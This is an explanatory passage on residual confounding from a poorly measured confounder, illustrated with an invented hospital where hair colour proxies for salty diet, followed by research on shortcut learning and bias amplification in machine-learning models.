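Hair colour still has no effect on blood pressure, but it is useful because it helps to show which answers are wrong. A fair-haired patient who answers "salty" has an even chance of being wrong, while a dark-haired patient who gives the same answer is almost certainly right. In this hospital, hair colour is as good a guide to diet as the questionnaire, since each is right 80% of the time.

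Epidemiologists call the leftover association residual confounding. Greenland (1980), in *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates*, showed that errors in recording a confounder cause a partial loss of the ability to control for it. How much control remains depends on how good the measurement is. In the invented hospital, the questionnaire's accuracy has the following effect:

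| Accuracy of the questionnaire | Hair-colour gap left within each answer |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 24.0 points |
| 70% | 21.4 points |
| 80% | 17.6 points |
| 90% | 11.2 points |
| 95% | 6.4 points |
| 100% | 0 points |

A questionnaire that is right 80% of the time removes only about a quarter of the original gap, and one that is right 90% of the time still leaves nearly half. A developer who reports having "adjusted for diet" may therefore have removed only a small part of its effect.

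Adjusting for a badly recorded yes-or-no confounder usually gives a result between the unadjusted figure and the true one, but not always. Epidemiologists assumed for many years that it always did. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2012), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, noted that this claim was often cited but unproven. They showed that it can fail, but holds if the confounder changes the outcome in the same direction in both groups. The invented hospital meets that condition, because a salty diet raises the rate of hypertension for both hair colours. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, generated 10,000 random versions of the problem and found that the adjusted figure fell between the unadjusted and true figures in 94% of them. It was usually closer to the unadjusted figure, as it is in the invented hospital,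 where the adjusted figure is 17.6, the unadjusted figure is 24 and the true figure is zero.

Adding more patients won't fix an adjustment that relies on a rough measurement. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduced it to about zero, but adjusting for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt only reduced it to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats using the rough ratings, ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths independently 92% of the time. Larger samples made such false findings more common because they made the leftover association easier to detect.

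Measurement error affects prediction models in the same way. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved for linear regression that the noisier the measurement of the true cause, the more weight the model puts on group membership, even with unlimited data. This happens only if the groups differ on average in the true cause, as dark-haired and fair-haired patients do here. When Khani and Liang added noise to real data on crime rates and students' grades, the weight on race or sex rose where the groups' averages differed.

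### How accurate real questionnaires are

Some salt questionnaires are less than 80% accurate, and others are more accurate. *Performance of a Salt Check Sheet for Screening Salt Intake* (Maruya, Sugawara and colleagues, 2026) compared a 13-question form with 24-hour urine samples from 154 Japanese adults. At the best cut-off for men, the form correctly classified 79.5% of those who ate at least 10 grams of salt a day, but only 61.1% of those who ate less. The full form was not useful for women, and a version with three questions had a sensitivity of 73.9% and a specificity of 58.8%. If the invented hospital's questionnaire had the error rates found in men, the hair-colour gap would be about 22 points among patients who answered "salty" and 20 among the rest, so adjusting for diet would remove very little of the gap.

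Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues' Spanish survey did much better, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 96.2%. Those error rates would leave gaps of about 5 and 10 points. However, the team tested the survey on only 61 patients and used the same patients to choose the cut-off, so it would probably do less well on other patients.

The assumption that mistakes have nothing to do with blood pressure may also be wrong. *Dietary reference values for sodium* reports that food-frequency questionnaires in five American studies underestimated sodium intake by 28% in men and 39% in women, and warns that people with hypertension may misreport more often than others. A patient told by a doctor to cut down on salt has a reason to misreport. If so, patients' answers would partly reflect their diagnosis, and the gap left by hair colour could be larger or smaller than 17.6 points.

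Errors in a record don't always leave residual confounding. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder*, consider doctors who decide whether to prescribe antidepressants partly based on a patient's recorded use of sedatives. The record may omit sedatives bought over the counter, but the doctors don't know about those either, so adjusting for the record is enough. Some confounding remains when doctors act on something they can see but that is poorly recorded, such as an elderly patient's frailty. In one of the team's simulations of this, the record had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a treatment with a true effect of 1 still appeared to have an effect of about 1.3.

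### Using the questionnaire and hair colour together

Suppose a developer trains one model on the questionnaire answer alone and another on the answer and hair colour together. At home, the answer is exactly as informative as hair colour, so the answer-only model gives probabilities of 0.52 and 0.28. It flags the 500 patients who answered "salty" and is 62% accurate.

The combined model uses the four rates in the table above as its probabilities. Only the 340 dark-haired patients who answered "salty" have a probability above 0.5, so they are the only ones it flags. It is correct for 196 patients with hypertension and 456 without it, an accuracy of 65.2%. An ordinary logistic regression would give slightly different probabilities (58%, 39% and 23%) but flag the same patients.

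Hair colour therefore improves the model on the home hospital's records. Khani and Liang's *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) lists noisy measurements of the real causes as one reason why even the best possible model may need a spurious feature for maximum accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information to the core features in training but not in deployment. Hair colour fits this definition if the core feature is the questionnaire answer and the model is meant for the second hospital. It doesn't fit if the core feature is the patient's true diet, because hair colour then adds no information even in the home hospital's records.

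*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) describes a real case in which such a feature helped. Among 77,836 American adults, a reported family history of bowel cancer predicted the disease in White participants but not in Black participants, probably because the information was less reliable for Black participants. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race corrected this and raised the overall AUROC slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613. This case differs from the invented one because the quality of the record varied between the groups, whereas the salt questionnaire is equally inaccurate for everyone.

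Whether to use a stand-in for a badly measured cause therefore depends on whether its link to that cause will last. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, simulated a similar problem in which an outcome had one measured and one unmeasured cause. Adding a stand-in for the unmeasured cause improved predictions while the link between the two held, but made them worse once the researchers disturbed the stand-in enough.

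That link is missing at the second hospital. Suppose half its patients eat a salty diet, as at the first hospital, and the questionnaire is just as accurate.

| Hair and answer | Patients | Probability from the combined model | Actual rate of hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, "salty" | 250 | 57.6% | 52% (130 patients) |
| Dark, "not salty" | 250 | 40.0% | 28% (70 patients) |
| Fair, "salty" | 250 | 40.0% | 52% (130 patients) |
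| Fair, "not salty" | 250 | 22.4% | 28% (70 patients) |

The combined model flags only the 250 patients in the top row. It is correct for 130 patients with hypertension and 480 without it, so its accuracy is 61%. The answer-only model flags everyone who answered "salty" and is still 62% accurate.

Although the two models differ by only one point, the combined model catches none of the 200 fair-haired patients with hypertension, while the answer-only model catches 130, or 65%. Both models catch 65% of the 200 dark-haired patients with hypertension.

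This failure barely changes accuracy because the two models disagree about only 250 people, the fair-haired patients who answered "salty". Of these, 130 have hypertension and 120 don't. The answer-only model flags all 250 and the combined model flags none, so the answer-only model makes ten more correct predictions in 1,000, a difference that chance could easily reverse in a real test. The failure is clearer in the AUROC. The combined model's AUROC falls from 0.665 at its home hospital to 0.594 at the other, below the 0.625 that the answer-only model scores at both.

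The combined model also misses all 140 fair-haired patients with hypertension at the home hospital. Its decisions there do fit the threshold, because fair-haired patients who answer "salty" have a 40% risk. At the second hospital the same group has a 52% risk and should be flagged, but the model still estimates 40%. A developer who doubts that the link between hair colour and hypertension will hold can leave hair colour out, which lowers accuracy at the home hospital by 3.2 percentage points, or try reweighting the patients during training.

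### What a lower threshold would change

The complete failure for fair-haired patients also depends on the threshold of 0.5, which gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms. A false alarm might lead to no more than a few minutes with a blood pressure cuff, while a missed case could go untreated for years, so a hospital would have good reason to set the threshold much lower.

At a threshold of 0.3, the combined model would flag everyone at the second hospital except fair-haired patients who answered "not salty". It would catch all of the dark-haired patients with hypertension and 65% of the fair-haired ones, but it would also flag all 300 dark-haired patients with normal blood pressure and 120 of the 300 fair-haired ones. Its accuracy would fall to 51%. The answer-only model would flag the same people as before and remain 62% accurate.

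## Why training picks up an incidental feature

At the invented hospital, hair colour improves predictions only because the questionnaire is often wrong. It is harder to explain why image networks often use an incidental feature even when the genuine features would be enough on their own.

### When the genuine features are imperfect

Patients with the same features sometimes have different outcomes, so on hospital data even the best model has some loss. Information theorists call the lowest average log loss that a model can reach with the features *X* the conditional entropy of the label *Y*, written H(*Y* | *X*). Giving the model an extra attribute *A* lowers this minimum by

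I(*Y*; *A* | *X*) = H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *A*)

This is the conditional mutual information between the label and the attribute, given the other features. It measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label when the other features are already known. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the attribute and the label are unrelated among patients with the same other features.

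The usual unit is the bit, which equals 0.693 on the natural-log scale of the training loss. Without any features, the best a model can do at the invented hospital is give every patient a probability of 0.40, for an average loss of 0.971 bits. Hair colour alone lowers this to 0.927, a reduction of about 0.044 bits per patient. It lowers the loss by about 0.022 bits if the model already has the questionnaire answer, and not at all if the model has the patient's true diet. The true diet alone lowers the loss by 0.125 bits.

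These amounts are small, but if an amount is above zero, the best possible model for the hospital's own patients uses the attribute, whether or not the correlation holds anywhere else.

Real training only approximates this ideal. A penalty on large weights can shrink or remove a weak feature, and a small sample can make an irrelevant one look predictive. With 200 patients, a yes-or-no attribute unrelated to the disease will appear, on average, to provide about 0.004 bits of information about it.

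The information argument probably explains, by itself, many of the shortcuts that models learn from hospital data. Patient records can't determine with certainty who will die or be readmitted, so they nearly always leave some uncertainty that an incidental feature could reduce.

### When the genuine features are enough

In some tasks, the input contains everything a model needs. A photograph of a cow shows the animal's shape, so a model doesn't need the grass behind it to label the image. Geirhos and colleagues still describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. In 2020 they grouped such failures under the name "shortcut learning". Researchers already had several names for them, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to navigate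 a maze by telling colours apart but were smelling the paint.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the information argument can't explain these cases. A model could reduce its loss to zero using the genuine feature alone, and its predictions would then also hold elsewhere.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause by studying tasks that should be easy. They imposed five constraints, each of which rules out a more obvious reason for failure:

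1. The genuine features predict the label perfectly in every setting.
2. The genuine features have the same distribution in every setting, so a new hospital wouldn't bring harder cases.
3. Among patients with the same label, the attribute is unrelated to the genuine features.
4. The attribute takes only two values in the training data.
5. The attribute and the genuine features are separate inputs, so the model doesn't have to disentangle them.

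In the simplest such task, the genuine feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the attribute is also +1 or −1, so there are only four kinds of example. A linear classifier with the widest possible margin ignores the attribute, even if the attribute matches the label 99% of the time. A strong correlation alone therefore does not explain the failures. Nagarajan and colleagues traced them to two further causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

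### Geometric skew

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it predicts disease when the total is positive. A patient's margin is the total if the patient has the disease and the negative of the total if not, so a positive margin means a correct prediction.

Often many sets of weights classify every training patient correctly. When this happens, gradient descent, the usual training method, which reduces the loss through small, repeated adjustments, slowly approaches the widest-margin solution. This solution has the smallest overall weights that give every patient a margin of at least 1.

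In experiments with pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a model needs larger weights to fit more examples. They suspect this is because larger datasets contain more hard cases. When an attribute matches the label for most training patients, a model using only the genuine features can fit the few exceptions with smaller weights than it needs to fit everyone, a difference called the geometric skew.

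To see its effect, suppose the invented hospital had a blood measurement that was positive in everyone with hypertension and negative in everyone else. Most patients with hypertension have dark hair, and most of the others have fair hair. The many patients who fit this pattern include borderline cases, with measurements only 0.5 away from zero. The exceptions are so few that none of them happens to be closer to zero than 2. Let dark hair be +1 and fair hair −1, and let *w* be the weight on the measurement and *v* the weight on hair colour. A margin of at least 1 for everyone then requires

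0.5*w* + *v* ≥ 1 (borderline patients who fit the pattern)

2*w* − *v* ≥ 1 (the closest exceptions)

| Features used | *w* | *v* | Overall size, √(*w*² + *v*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Measurement and hair colour | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The measurement alone classifies everyone correctly, but the widest-margin solution also uses hair colour because this halves the overall size of the weights. For a new fair-haired patient with hypertension and a measurement of 0.5, the total is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model misses the disease. If the training data had included exceptions with measurements as close to zero as 0.5, the weight on hair colour would have been zero.

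For tasks that meet the five constraints, Nagarajan and colleagues proved limits on the weight of an attribute coded as +1 or −1. Leaving out some small terms, they are

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *v* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

where *r* is the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit everyone, using only genuine features in both cases. If *r* is 0.04, *v* is at least 0.6. If *r* is 0.95, *v* is at most about 0.05. Between these extremes the limits say little. In the blood-measurement example *r* is 0.25, which only places *v* between 0 and 3.

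The same team tested the idea on images by adding coloured lines to photographs of ten kinds of object. In half of the training pictures, the line's colour corresponded to the kind of object. When the colours no longer corresponded, the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, fell by about 10 percentage points or more.

A feature can lower a model's accuracy even if it has no correlation with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that about 20 of 18,000 training pictures were greenish and the rest bluish, regardless of the animal. The network's accuracy dropped by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were greenish. The researchers attribute this to the fact that subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives another picture of the animal. The network could use this picture for nearly all the training examples, but its light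 and dark areas were reversed in the greenish ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were greenish.

They found a similar failure in data on the height, weight and habits of 1,892 people, where the task was to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. A linear classifier trained on the original data classified everyone in the test set correctly and gave almost no weight to whether people used public transport. The team then selected a biased training set, much as Brown and colleagues did with the ages of X-ray patients. In this set, public transport use matched the label for 581 people but not for 10. The new classifier was 99.5% accurate for test subjects who fitted the pattern and 57.2% for the others.

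### Statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches the widest-margin solution extremely slowly, so a model can rely on an attribute for a long time even when that solution ignores it, as in the task with four kinds of example.

At the start of training, every patient contributes about the same loss. If the attribute matches the label for a share *p* of patients, the first step raises the attribute's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, the share of patients for whom it matches minus the share for whom it doesn't. Later steps reduce the attribute's influence relative to the genuine feature, but these adjustments are small because the model already fits most patients well and their losses are low.

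For the four-example task, Nagarajan and colleagues derived the exact ratio of the attribute's weight to the genuine feature's weight after training time *t*. They used a close relative of log loss and started both weights at zero:

ratio = [ln(1 + 2*pt*) − ln(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*)] / [ln(1 + 2*pt*) + ln(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*)]

| Training time *t* | Attribute matches label for 50% | For 80% | For 95% |
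|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Training 10,000 times as long, from 100 to 1,000,000, only reduces the ratio to about a third. A ratio below 1 causes no errors in this task, because the genuine feature always outweighs the attribute. It could cause errors if the genuine signs were faint in some patients or if the attribute became more pronounced.

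Other researchers also attribute the problem to the way the loss shrinks during training. Geirhos and colleagues write that log loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that once a model has used a shortcut to fit most of the training examples confidently, the remaining loss does little to push it towards the genuine features.

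Real data usually contain both kinds of skew, so Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with only the statistical kind. They made two versions of each of 30,000 digit images, one in which the attribute matched the label and one in which it didn't. They added copies of the matching versions until they outnumbered the non-matching ones ten to one. Copies add no new hard cases, so the widest-margin solution stays the same, but a network trained on the unbalanced set was still more vulnerable to changes in the attribute than one trained on the balanced set.

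When both skews disappear, the upper limits on the attribute's weight fall to zero. In tasks that meet the five constraints, linear models therefore fail only if at least one skew is present. But in a similar experiment with photographs, a neural network trained on data with neither skew was still not completely robust, and the researchers suspect other causes specific to neural networks.

### Features that are easy to learn

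The five constraints do not account for some real features being much easier to extract than others. In an X-ray, a bright marker in the corner may be far easier to detect than a faint shadow on the lung.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to identify the class. A network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate, but four standard networks trained on the joined pictures relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random did not affect their predictions, while replacing the digits lowered their accuracy to chance.

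Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple models. In experiments on synthetic data, researchers measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces its best decision boundary needs. Networks used a feature that needed one piece and was 95% accurate, and ignored features that needed six pieces and were 100% accurate. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones perfectly. Simplicity bias therefore made the networks less accurate even on test data from the same source as the training data. Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because each relied on the same simple feature.

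*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The study varied the two independently. In one experiment, a ResNet classified images containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. When the circle covered four times the square's area, the network relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even when it predicted the class less accurately than the square's. On synthetic data, deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the more available feature, while linear models had relatively little.

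Linear models can also rely on shortcuts. Puli and colleagues trained one on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature predicted the label perfectly, another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the perfect feature's. The model classified every training example correctly but was less than 40% accurate on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and the noise to fit the exceptions.

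These two results probably differ because the datasets did. In Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data, the features could not separate the classes perfectly, so a linear model had a single best solution, and rescaling a feature would not change the model's predictions. Puli and colleagues' data allowed many solutions that separated the classes perfectly. Which of them has the widest margin depends on the scale of the features, because a feature with large values needs only a small weight. Developers can put the columns of a table on a common scale, but they can't easily do the same for everything visible in an image.

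### How large models memorise exceptions

Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more than enough adjustable numbers to fit every training example perfectly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, examined what happens to patterns and exceptions as models grow to this size.

In one task, the model had to identify blond people in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond celebrities were men, so the model could use gender as a shortcut. In another task, water birds mostly appeared against water and land birds against land. The researchers gave rare groups, such as blond men, more weight so that every group counted equally in the training loss. They then measured the model's error on the group where it did worst.

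One simulation used 3,000 training examples in which an incidental attribute matched the label 90% of the time. The features that revealed this attribute were much less noisy than the genuine ones.

| Task | Worst-group error, best smaller model | Worst-group error, very large models |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

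Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large one. The large models classified the rare training examples perfectly but did badly on new examples from the same groups, which suggests they had memorised the training examples. In the simulation, increasing the model's size stopped doing harm when the researchers replaced the shortcut features with noise or made the groups equal in size.

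Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much each solution has to memorise. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training patients fit a pattern and 50 are exceptions, and that the genuine features are noisy enough to give the wrong answer for 20% of patients. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 50 exceptions, while one that uses the genuine features has to memorise 200 patients. For a linear model, memorising more patients takes larger weights. The team proved that

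(size of weights using the shortcut)² ≤ *a* + *b* × number of exceptions

(size of weights using the genuine features)² ≥ *c* × number of all patients

where *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. If exceptions are rare enough, the solution with the smallest weights uses the shortcut.

Upweighting the exceptions doesn't change this calculation. A large model can bring the loss on every training patient close to zero, where multiplying it by 10 or 20 makes little difference. With a linear model, gradient descent ends up at the same widest-margin solution with or without the extra weight.

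Subsampling, which means discarding patients from the majority until the groups are equal, does change how many patients the model must memorise. If the developer keeps all 50 exceptions and only 50 of the other patients, the model must still memorise 50 people to use the shortcut, but now only about 20 to use the genuine features. Nagarajan and colleagues' work supports the same conclusion, because extra copies of the exceptions can remove statistical skew but leave geometric skew unchanged.

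Subsampling the celebrity photographs left only 3.4% of the training data, but a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as that of the best small network trained with upweighting. A large network trained in the ordinary way on all the photographs had an average error of only 4.6%, so the improvement for blond men came with a considerably higher average error.

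Upweighting works better if developers also penalise large parameter values strongly enough to stop the model from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues found that this reduced worst-group error in large models but again raised average error.

### From simple theory to large pretrained models

Most of these proofs concern linear models, and many require the genuine feature to predict the label perfectly or the exceptions to be extremely rare. One of Sagawa and colleagues' theorems, for instance, applies when at most about one example in 2,000 is an exception. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure, even in simple tasks.

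Recent theory extends to some nonlinear networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network learning a rule in which the label depends on whether two yes-or-no features differ. Neither feature predicts the label alone, so the rule is harder to learn than a direct correlation. The paper proves that a spurious feature dominates if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a standard approximation for very wide networks to show that they learn a spurious feature faster than the genuine one early in training if the spurious feature is strong and common enough.

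Experiments in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also fit the memorisation account. The networks relied almost exclusively on simple shortcuts such as background brightness. They often classified the exceptions in the training data perfectly but did poorly on new ones. They tended to do better when the correlation was weaker and only one group went against it.

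Large pretrained models still use shortcuts, even though they learn from far more varied data than a single hospital could supply. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best models frequently relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen, but reduced their overall performance. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an audit of 194 vision-language models.

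These audits didn't use hospital records, so they can't show how often a large pretrained model would learn a local pattern like the one between hair colour and diet. A model that wasn't trained on a hospital's records can't have learned that hospital's patterns. Once developers fine-tune it on those records using log loss, the information argument applies to it as it does to a small regression.

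## How a model amplifies the pattern it has learned

In the invented hospital's records, 52% of dark-haired patients and 28% of fair-haired patients have hypertension. A model reproduces this pattern if its predictions differ between the groups by the same 24 points, and amplifies it if they differ by more. Amplification can happen when a threshold turns moderate probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, or when training gives some features too much weight. A model can also widen the gap in later records by changing whom doctors test and treat.

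### Measuring amplification

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used a measure from Wang and Russakovsky's *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021). For each group *a* and class *t*, it compares how often the model predicts the class with how often the class is correct:

Δ = P(predicted class is *t* | group *a*) − P(true class is *t* | group *a*)

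If the group and the class occur together more often than they would by chance, Δ counts as it stands. Otherwise its sign flips. The measure is the average over all combinations of group and class. For the model that uses only hair colour, with the threshold at 0.5, the calculation is:

| Group and class | True share | Predicted share | Δ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hair, hypertension | 52% | 100% | +0.48 | 0.48 |
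| Dark hair, no hypertension | 48% | 0% | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Fair hair, hypertension | 28% | 0% | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Fair hair, no hypertension | 72% | 100% | +0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | | | | 0.38 |

With two groups and two classes, the score is always half the growth in the gap. Here the gap grows by 76 points, from 24 to 100, so the score is 38. A score of zero means the model reproduces the gap exactly, and a negative score means it narrows the gap.

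The measure is called directional because it separates the attribute's effect on the predicted label from the label's effect on the predicted attribute. Under an older measure, an image model appeared to exaggerate the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but predicted men too often in pictures with keyboards. A clinical model usually predicts only the disease, so only the attribute's effect on the predicted label applies.

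The measure can miss amplification, as Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) illustrate in *DPA* with pictures of people cooking. Suppose half the cooks are women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't. A model could learn to associate hairnets with both women and cooking, yet the measure would still give zero because the recorded labels contain no gap to amplify. Tokas and colleagues instead train one program to guess the true labels from the attribute and another to guess the model's predictions from it, then compare how well the two do.

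### Thresholds

The hair-only model's probabilities match the true rates at the home hospital, so its amplification comes entirely from the threshold. The same thing happens, to different degrees, with the other models from the worked example:

| Features used | Gap in average probability | Dark-haired patients flagged | Fair-haired patients flagged | Gap in decisions | Directional measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
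| Hair colour | 24 points | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0.38 |
| Hair colour and diet answer | 24 points | 68% | 0% | 68 points | 0.22 |
| Diet answer | 8.6 points | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.06 |
| True diet | 24 points | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 0.18 |

The last two models amplify the gap without using hair colour, because diet is correlated with hair colour in this hospital. A positive score therefore does not prove that a model relies on the attribute. A lower score also does not always mean a better model. The model given the true diet is the most accurate of the four, but it amplifies the gap more than the model given only the questionnaire answer.

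The hospital could avoid this amplification by flagging a random 52% of dark-haired patients and a random 28% of fair-haired patients. The gap in decisions would then be 24 points, but the hair-only model's accuracy would fall from 62% to about 55%. Showing doctors the probability instead of a flag also preserves the gap, at least until they apply their own cut-off.

The result depends on the threshold. The hair-only model has a gap of 100 points at any threshold above 0.28 and up to 0.52. At 0.28 or below it flags everybody, and above 0.52 it flags nobody. In both cases the gap disappears and the directional measure is −0.12.

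Wang and Russakovsky show how much the threshold can affect amplification. They re-examined an image model that labelled 75.6% of pictures as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Adjusting the threshold to match the true figure reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001 on the older measure. A more complex correction by the measure's inventors had reduced it only to 0.021.

Matching the overall rate of hypertension would not narrow the gap at the invented hospital. The model that uses hair colour and the diet answer flags 34% of patients, while 40% have hypertension. To match that rate, it could flag another 60 patients, chosen at random from the 320 to whom it gives a 40% probability of hypertension. On average, half of these would have dark hair and half fair hair, so the gap in flagging rates between the two groups would stay at 68 points.

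### Features with too much weight

Training can add amplification of its own when it gets the weights wrong. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, studied this with a different measure, which ignores groups:

bias = share of cases the model predicts as positive − share that are truly positive

The two measures can give different results for the same model. The model that uses hair colour and the diet answer predicts hypertension too rarely, so its bias by this definition is 34% − 40% = −6 points, but it shows strong amplification on the directional measure. Leino and colleagues' results therefore concern overprediction of a class and do not directly show that a gap between groups grows.

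They first asked how much bias even the best possible classifier would have. In their set-up, each feature follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution within each class, and the features are independent of one another among patients of the same class. Let *p* be the share of cases in the more common class and *D* the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations across all the features. The most accurate classifier predicts the common class for this share of cases:

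1 − (1 − *p*)Φ(β + *D*/2) − *p*Φ(β − *D*/2), with β = −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]/*D*

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below *z*. If the common class makes up 75% of cases, the formula gives:

| Distance between the classes (*D*) | Share predicted as the common class | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 4 points |
| 1 | 89% | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 99% | 24 points |

When the features barely separate the classes, the classifier does best by nearly always choosing the common one. This is the threshold effect again, and removing it would make the predictions less accurate. It disappears when the classes are equally common. Leino and colleagues also found it in real medical data, with a simple classifier overpredicting the common class by 8 points in a diabetes dataset whose classes were fairly close together and by 2 points in a breast cancer dataset whose classes were further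 apart.

The researchers then made the two classes equally common, so that any remaining bias had to come from training. Each class had one strong feature that pointed to it, and a varying number of weak features all pointed to the same class. A weak feature's average differed between the classes by as much as a strong feature's, but its variance was ten times as large, so it predicted the class much less reliably. The team trained logistic regressions by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small part of the data at a time. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 training cases and averaged the results of 100 runs.

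The models gave the weak features too much weight and overpredicted the class those features pointed to. The bias increased with the number of weak features and decreased as the training set grew. Each excess weight might do little harm alone, but the errors add up when most of the features point the same way. In another experiment, which varied the noise in 256 weak features, bias appeared only when the features were noisy enough, and larger training sets required noisier features to produce it. When the features were extremely noisy, training eventually reduced their weights and the bias shrank.

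The training method also affects the bias. Logistic regression had less bias, and in fewer situations, when it was fitted with a different algorithm, L-BFGS. A support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, had little bias with its usual fitting method. When the team trained it by stochastic gradient descent instead, it had as much bias as logistic regression.

If training has overweighted weak features, removing them should reduce bias without lowering accuracy. On a prostate dataset with many features, removing them reduced the bias from 47 to 10 points and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%. On a colon dataset, the bias fell only from 23.1 to 22.6 points. The share of the bias that is avoidable therefore varies a great deal between datasets.

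This problem could arise in data from a small hospital that records hundreds of attributes. Hair colour alone would probably have little effect, but many weak features that all pointed to hypertension could lead the model to predict it too often.

### Experiments with image models

Hall and colleagues tested directly whether training widens gaps between groups. They used pictures of clothes and everyday objects, and randomly assigned half of the object types to a positive class and half to a negative one. They created two groups by turning some pictures into photographic negatives. In one typical dataset, they inverted 20% of the pictures in the positive class and 80% of those in the negative class. Diet and hair colour have the same split in the invented hospital, but here a picture's content fully determines its class. A perfect model would therefore not amplify the gap, unlike a model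 of hypertension, which has to make predictions under uncertainty.

**Strength of the pattern.** Amplification was zero when inversion was unrelated to class. It generally increased as the pattern became stronger, then fell as the pattern became nearly perfect, since a gap that is already 100 points cannot grow. On the harder set of object pictures, the measure became negative when the pattern was nearly perfect. The researchers suspect that the network sometimes failed to detect inversion, because a separate network trained to recognise it was only 96% accurate on these pictures.

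Both small and large networks amplified the pattern more than medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to extract, which here was the inversion, while a large one can extract both kinds of feature and use the group to make its predictions more confident. Amplification was also lowest with a moderate penalty on large weights. That penalty was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tuned only for accuracy would have ended up with more amplification than necessary.

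**Amount of data.** Amplification was low when the training set was very small, apparently because the network fitted accidental details instead of learning the pattern. Beyond a certain point, adding more training pictures also reduced it. This seems to conflict with Leino and colleagues' finding that bias was greatest with the fewest cases. But they measured bias differently, and the bias they found came from many weak features, while Hall and colleagues' networks could use one obvious sign. The training sets also differed in size, since even a tenth of Hall and colleagues' object pictures is 5,000 examples.

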